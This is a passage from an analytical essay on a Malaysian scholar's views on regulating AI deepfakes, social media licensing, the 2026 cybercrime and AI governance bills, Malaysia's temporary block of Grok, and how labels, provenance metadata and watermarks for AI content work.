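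Other countries in the region have gone further. The Philippines required campaigns to disclose their use of AI in its 2025 elections, although Jalli says enforcement was imperfect and that civil society groups were concerned about speech. Singapore passed a bill in 2024 against AI-generated content that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. It is close to the kind of law Zainul recommended in 2019, which would target a single harm and state its purpose.

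Of the three cases, a new rule would help most in this one, which is also the one that worried him in 2023. A narrow ban on forged videos of candidates, with a named body to make quick decisions, could meet his demand for precision. But officials who can remove a clip two days before a vote could also remove a genuine one that embarrasses the government, which is the risk he feared. The next general election is due by February 2028 and may come earlier, so a task force that starts from scratch could easily finish too late.

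### Sexual images of classmates

In the April 2025 school case, the student allegedly used AI to make nude images of girls at his private secondary school and sold them for RM2 each. Lim says two laws apply. Section 292 of the Penal Code covers making and circulating obscene material. The Sexual Offences Against Children Act 2017 covers making, sharing and possessing child pornography, with heavier penalties. She says the Act's definition of child pornography covers any visual, audio or written representation, including realistic images, whether the child is real or synthetic.

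The Penang Institute reads the 2017 Act differently. The Act defines a child as a person under 18, and the institute takes this to mean a real child, so that a wholly generated image falls outside the Act. Lim's reading seems stronger if the definition is as wide as she reports, but only a court or an amendment can settle this. The disagreement matters less in this case because the girls were real and identifiable, and the institute's objection is about images of children who don't exist.

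Adult victims have weaker legal protection. The Penang Institute finds that the Penal Code doesn't criminalise using AI to put a woman's face on another body, because the sections on obscenity and on insulting a person's modesty assume real images. Lim thinks section 292 does cover AI-generated pornography, and that prosecutors needn't prove malice. Even if she is right, an obscenity offence depends on whether the picture is indecent. It doesn't take into account the woman's lack of consent, which is what makes the picture an injury to her.

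A specific law against making sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent would have a clear purpose, as Said and Nabilah partly recognised. South Korea updated its sex crime laws in 2020 to include deepfakes. The offence would also be easy to define narrowly, and the chilling effect that worries Zainul would be small, because hardly anyone needs to make such images to take part in public debate.

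### The bills of 2026

The lower house of parliament has since passed the Cybercrime Bill 2026, on 1 July, which would create offences for deepfakes and for spreading manipulated intimate images, according to Astro Awani's *Dewan Rakyat lulus RUU Jenayah Siber 2026* (2026). The Star's *New cybercrime law to tackle deepfakes, intimate images, says Zahid* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, argued that existing law was inadequate for both. Sallehuddin and Rahim (2026), in *Malaysian parliament passes Bill to prosecute complex cyber threats better*, report that the bill would also repeal the Computer Crimes Act and help Malaysia meet its obligations under two international cybercrime conventions. It was still a bill on 21 July, when Daniele (2026), in *Malaysia set for ‘timely’ overhaul of old law*, quoted analysts who expected it to close critical gaps and give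 the authorities greater reach against criminals overseas.

Jalli writes that prosecutors would have to prove intent, purpose and consequence. This protects people who share false content in good faith, whom Zainul and Chua worried about in 2021. It also makes convictions harder, although police can search a suspect's messages and payments for evidence of motive.

Most of the opposition has been to the bill's investigative powers. *Dewan Rakyat passes Cybercrimes Bill* (Morden, Buang and Sheik Mazrul, 2026) reports that MPs raised surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. According to a Tamil-language report by Malaysiakini (2026), the Malaysian Media Council objected to clause 40, which would let investigators collect traffic data in real time with only the public prosecutor's permission and require the service provider to keep it secret. The council had similar concerns about clauses 38,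 39 and 41, which allow investigators to intercept communications and, in some circumstances, to access computers without a warrant. An opposition MP, Ahmad Fadhli Shaari, also questioned whether heavier penalties alone would reduce cybercrime. Zainul had made a similar argument about fake news in 2019.

Zahid replied that every power in the bill was subject to checks and balances. In Berita Harian's *Zahid* (2026) he denied that the bill was a tool for controlling political differences or restricting free speech. His assurance would be easier to accept if a judge had to approve each use of the powers beforehand. Parliament could also have created the offence on intimate images without adding these powers. Zainul does not appear to have commented on the bill. The bill is more specific about harms than the fake news laws he criticised. But he had warned about the unintended consequences of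 rushed laws, and the lower house passed this one nine days after Zahid introduced it.

A separate AI Governance Bill is moving more slowly. In November 2025 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, called it nearly complete. The National AI Office opened a public consultation on it on 10 July 2026, and Jalli describes the bill as still at the pre-drafting stage. It would divide responsibility between an AI system's developers and deployers according to how much control each has. Consulting the public before drafting is close to what Zainul asked for in 2024. But the proposal does not include rules for election campaigns, so even passing it quickly would not change the legal position of the candidate video.

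## What does he ask of platforms, and would labels on AI content help?

Zainul wants social media companies to let outsiders check how they moderate content, and since mid-2024 he has supported requiring the large ones to hold a licence. He has said very little about labels on AI content. Most of his writing on platforms isn't about AI, but it matters for deepfakes because so many of them appear on these platforms.

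He argued that platforms should be more open about moderation in *Responsible political discourse rests on balance of free speech, objectivity* (ISIS Malaysia, June 2023), published before that year's state elections. He wrote that AI already checked most posts, but platforms did not disclose how well they had trained it on Malaysian problems, how many human moderators they assigned to the country, or whether the AI or the moderators could understand local slang. His example was a set of videos calling for a repeat of 13 May 1969, when Malays and Chinese fought in deadly riots. Anyone who doesn't know the history sees only a date, and he said that none of the platforms' existing resources could catch the videos.

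He asked the companies to publish figures on the scale of the problem, explain why they acted on some posts and not others, and prioritise posts flagged by trusted local election monitors. None of these requests would have forced a company to remove anything. When the government threatened Meta with legal action that same month, he told Ayamany and Morden (2023) that Meta should be "more sensitive towards our sociocultural leanings", especially when officials' requests concerned legitimately sensitive topics.

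His next article, ISIS Malaysia's *Ensuring transparency in govt's social media removal requests* (2024), explains how platforms handle those requests. When the MCMC reports a post, the platform first checks it against its own rules and removes it everywhere if it breaks them. Otherwise, the platform considers whether the post breaks Malaysian law and, if so, may hide it in Malaysia only. In the first half of 2023, the authorities reported 847 items to TikTok, which removed 373 entirely and restricted another 410 within the country. Meta restricted about 3,100 items over the same period but did not publish the number of requests, so outsiders could not work out how often it complied.

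He didn't trust platforms or the government to decide alone what should be removed. Companies have commercial interests and no democratic mandate, while a government with the final say could censor its critics. He proposed that platforms send the requests they receive to the Lumen Database, a public archive of takedown demands, and that the law require more detailed reports from companies that would not publish them voluntarily. He also wanted the government to stop using "fake news" as a category. It accounted for 15.6% of the 25,642 removals that the MCMC requested in 2023, or about 4,000 items. The official deepfake totals similarly don't show what kind of content was involved. A public register couldn't reproduce sexual images, but it could record whether each request concerned a sexual image, a scam or a politician.

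### From caution to licensing

By May 2024 the government was planning to license social media, and Zainul thought this might be premature. In ISIS Malaysia's *Caution needed in approaching social media licensing* (2024), he accepted that the MCMC could not compel foreign platforms to remove even child pornography. But he feared that platforms, to get their licences renewed, would agree to more removals under section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, whose vague wording covered speech that merely annoyed someone. He compared this pressure to Malaysia's licensing of printing presses. He wanted the government to publish its removal requests and the platforms' decisions on them before it introduced licences.

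Eleven weeks later he was more willing to accept them. Zainul and Khoo (2024) wrote about online scams, in which Malaysians had lost more than RM1.2 billion the year before. Scammers had deepfaked the head of Malaysia's stock exchange, a former religious affairs minister and a former badminton world number one. Harsher punishments often can't reach scammers abroad, and most big platforms already banned scams, so protection depended on how well they enforced those bans. Zainul and Khoo concluded that regulating platforms was "crucial" and that licensing could help if robust safeguards protected free speech. They did not say what those safeguards should be, or repeat his earlier condition that transparency should come first.

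The Asia Internet Coalition, which represents large technology companies, then wrote to the prime minister to object. It argued that licensing would burden users, that self-regulation was more flexible and that regulation would harm innovation. Zainul and Khoo replied in the New Straits Times with *Social media platforms cannot hide behind "narrative of neutrality"* (2024). They wrote that platforms are not neutral, because their algorithms promote some content over other content, often to keep people engaged. They added that self-regulation had not stopped scams or child sexual abuse, and that none of the companies the coalition represented had subscribed to Malaysia's voluntary Content Code. They compared the companies' transparency reports to students marking their own exams.

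This is a good answer on self-regulation, since companies that ignore a voluntary code have little credibility when they recommend one. The point about algorithms is less complete, because licensing also covers messaging services such as WhatsApp, where people mostly see what their contacts send them.

Their reply also does little to answer a different objection, from people with no stake in the companies' profits. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-speech organisation, and the Malaysian group CIJ warned that licensing was a misguided attempt to increase control over online speech. Zainul and Khoo encouraged readers to be sceptical of government overreach but added that platforms don't have "clean hands" either, which is true but doesn't make the licensing authority any less likely to abuse its power.

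Licensing took effect on 1 January 2025, but several companies resisted. Google questioned whether YouTube fitted the definition of a social media service, and X said it had fewer than the eight million Malaysian users that trigger the rule, according to Fulcrum's *Will Malaysia's New Social Media License Shield Users or Curb Freedom?*. A year later the MCMC began treating every service above the threshold as licensed, whether or not it had applied. This mattered because the Online Safety Act 2025, which came into force the same day, places its duties only on licensed services. Those duties include reducing risks, protecting children and giving users clear ways to report content.

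Zainul told Yusof (2026) that this was a "bold move" and that the MCMC had the "moral high ground" after giving platforms more than a year to apply. The research centre he co-founded with MCMC support opened that month.

So he did change his position on licences. In 2024 he wanted the removal requests made public before any licences were issued, but in Yusof's article he welcomes the licences without mentioning the requests. He seems to have dropped that condition, though he may have raised the requests and Yusof may have left them out. His view of the companies did not change. The contents page of ISIS Malaysia's *ISIS Focus 17* (2022) already lists his essay "Speech mustn't fall under social media giants' purview". He also did not start approving of everything the state proposed. His ISIS Malaysia page lists an October 2025 article with Khoo titled "Keep the focus on protecting children,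 not removing online anonymity".

Benjamin Loh, the Monash scholar who also commented on the durian picture, told Yusof that licensing was "not really" likely to change how platforms deal with scams and harmful content. He said Malaysia tends to judge success by how platforms respond to takedown requests, and has no independent measure of whether enforcement works. A platform can do well by that standard by removing whatever officials ask it to, which is close to what worried Zainul in May 2024.

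### AI as the moderator

The conduct requirements that came with licensing include measures to manage deepfakes and harmful AI-generated content, according to SoyaCincau (2024), a Malaysian technology site. The platforms mainly use AI to find such material. When the company laid off Malaysian moderators in October 2024, a spokesperson said automated technology now removed 80% of the content that broke TikTok's rules. An employee told Yusof (2024) that moderators had been tagging videos to train the AI.

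Zainul told Yusof that AI could be more efficient than people at that scale, "but efficiency is no guarantee for effectiveness". He said there were questions about the algorithms' accuracy and that no third party had assessed the systems.

TikTok's figure doesn't answer him. Suppose users post 1,000 videos that break the rules, and the platform removes 500 of them, 400 by machine. The machines have done 80% of the removals, and half of the bad videos are still up. An assessor would need to know two other things:

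- recall, the share of all rule-breaking videos that the system catches
- precision, the share of the videos it removes that really broke the rules.

Estimating recall requires a random sample of everything on the platform, including what the system left alone, judged by people who understand the language and the politics. The sample would need enough Malaysian material to show whether the system misses content like the 13 May videos. Only the company can provide that sample, so Zainul is right to ask for outside access. Loh said at the time that AI was "definitely not reliable enough". Models have improved a great deal since then and he may no longer be right, but outsiders would still need access to check.

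Zainul told Goh (2024) of Nikkei Asia that he expected the technology to keep improving. He asked whether it was adequate to deal with the harms people already faced, and why anyone should expect less safety from social media than from pharmaceuticals, energy or cars.

### Defective products and the Grok block

He expanded that comparison in August 2025 in an opinion piece for The Edge, his longest published argument about generative AI. The piece, ISIS Malaysia's *Let's take a closer look at the rules Big Tech plays by* (2025), begins with a company whose products turn out to be defective because it hardly tested them. Injured customers could usually sue. He found it "baffling" that technology companies escape similar responsibility, and thought governments risked making the same mistake with generative AI that they had made with social media.

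He rejected the common claim that governments are too slow and ignorant to regulate technology, arguing that they already regulate aerospace, biomedicine and nuclear power. He also rejected another common claim, that regulation prevents innovation, because nobody exempts a cancer drug from testing just because it might be a breakthrough. He accused AI companies of deploying products before the rules catch up so that they can negotiate from a dominant position. His main example was copyright. Companies trained their models on other people's work without asking, and now a large newspaper can afford the lawyers to win a deal, but a freelance designer can't.

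The tone is much harsher than in February 2024, when he warned against "technophobic" reactions. The harms of generative AI he lists include lost jobs, inequality, environmental damage and a teenager's death allegedly linked to a chatbot. He doesn't mention deepfakes or disinformation.

He admits to taking some liberties with the analogy, which combines two kinds of law. Product liability law compensates people after a defective product injures them, while other laws require approval before a product is sold. He overstates how common the second kind is when he says that every other industry must prove its products safe first. Drug and aircraft makers need approval, but a furniture maker can generally sell a new chair without it.

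The comparison fits an AI image generator better than a social network, because the generator produces the harmful picture itself, while a social network hosts and promotes posts that other people make. The generator's maker can often foresee the misuse and change the design. But some misuse involves no defect. A picture of durians in a forest is a good output, and so is a competent rewrite of a news story. The harm comes from what people later do with them, and refusing all such requests would make the tool useless to everyone else.

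The comparison soon did fit one case, that of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had found that it would digitally undress people in photographs, including children. On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first state to restrict access to Grok, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school. Malaysia followed a day later. Experts told Ang (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*, that government action had probably been inevitable because such images had become so easy to make.

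The MCMC had sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical protections. X's replies relied mainly on users reporting bad content. The MCMC said this "failed to address the inherent risks" arising from the tool's design and operation, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). Users can report an image only after it exists, when the woman in it has already been harmed, but a tool that refuses the request prevents that harm.

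Zainul does not appear to have commented on the block. Ten days earlier, he had given Yusof much the same reason for supporting the Online Safety Act. He said the Act's duties are meant to affect "system design and platform incentives", which can prevent harm on a larger scale than moderating individual posts. He might have been less comfortable with the law involved, since the MCMC's notices cited section 233, which he had criticised as too vague. The Online Safety Act might not have applied in this case. X disputes that it has eight million Malaysian users, and Yusof did not list it among the services affected by the new licensing rule.

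The MCMC restored access to Grok on 23 January. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that X had confirmed the required safeguards were in place and that the authorities would keep monitoring. The MCMC's statement, as Bernama reported it, does not mention an independent test. By the standard Zainul and Khoo applied to transparency reports, X had assessed its own compliance.

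### Labels, watermarks and metadata

Zainul's remarks on disclosure are mostly about who is behind a message. According to his ISIS Malaysia page, he told the broadcaster Astro Awani in December 2022 that social media users have a right to know whether content is organic or paid for, and that platforms should take explaining this more seriously. One of his complaints about AI in May 2023 was the lack of disclosure, but he didn't specify what anyone should disclose. He does not appear to have commented publicly on watermarking.

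In July 2025 the government proposed compulsory labels on AI-generated content. There are three main ways to mark such content. The durian picture from Raub is a useful test for them because the man who made it shared it with fellow AI users and had little reason to hide how he made it.

A visible label is a notice on or beside the picture. It needs no special software, and anyone who can read it can understand it. A notice beside a picture on Facebook may stay there when someone uses the site's share button, but it disappears when someone saves the picture and sends it on WhatsApp. Words printed on the picture itself would be safer, though someone could still crop them out.

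Provenance metadata is a record, stored inside a file, of which program made the file and how it was edited afterwards. Under C2PA, the main technical standard, the program adds a cryptographic signature to the record so that software can detect later changes to the record or the picture. This would have identified the durian picture reliably as long as people passed on the original file. But a screenshot is a new file without the old record, and many services discard metadata when they compress an upload.

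The generator puts a watermark in the picture itself by making tiny changes to the pixels, in a pattern that people can't see but matching software can find. The watermark can survive a screenshot and some cropping, so it had the best chance of staying on the durian picture when people shared it outside the group. A villager in Raub wouldn't run a detector on the picture, so the platform would have to scan uploads and label any that had a watermark. Heavy editing can destroy a watermark, and one company's detector usually can't read another company's.

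Text is harder to mark because it has no pixels to alter. One method uses a secret key to pick half of the vocabulary at random before each word, and makes the model favour that half. Ordinary writing of n words will contain about n/2 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √n/2, so a 400-word article will contain about 200, give or take 10. A count of 260 would be six standard deviations too high, which chance could not plausibly explain. In a 25-word post, the same proportion is about 16 favoured words instead of the expected 12 or 13, and ordinary posts often contain that many. The method could therefore catch a fake news article, at least until someone paraphrased it with another model, but it would be of little use on a fake account's short comments.

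All of these work best on people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. A scammer who copies the king's voice won't label it, and he can run a downloadable model on his own computer with the watermark switched off. If labels became common, viewers might even trust his video more because it had none. Viewers can't tell from a missing mark whether a video is real, because the tool may never have added one or someone may have removed it.

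An AI label also wouldn't show voters whether the prime minister's digital double speaks for the party or the government, or whether a party has paid an influencer. For political campaigns, the disclosure of who paid, which Zainul asked for in 2022, would probably help more than an AI label, although it too depends on the sponsor's honesty or on a platform that investigates.

Compulsory labels would still have done some good in Raub, where the harm came from lost context. It is unclear whether Malaysia will require them. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, presented the AI Governance Bill as a preventive layer against deepfakes and synthetic content (The Star, *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind*, 2026). By October he was describing testing, safety controls and human oversight for high-risk systems, and expected to table the bill early in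 2027 (The Star, *Gobind*, 2026). On 24 November he told parliament that the bill would create a system for reporting AI incidents, and that a planned AI safety institute would develop standards and testing methods. Xinhua's report of that speech, *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026), does not mention labels.
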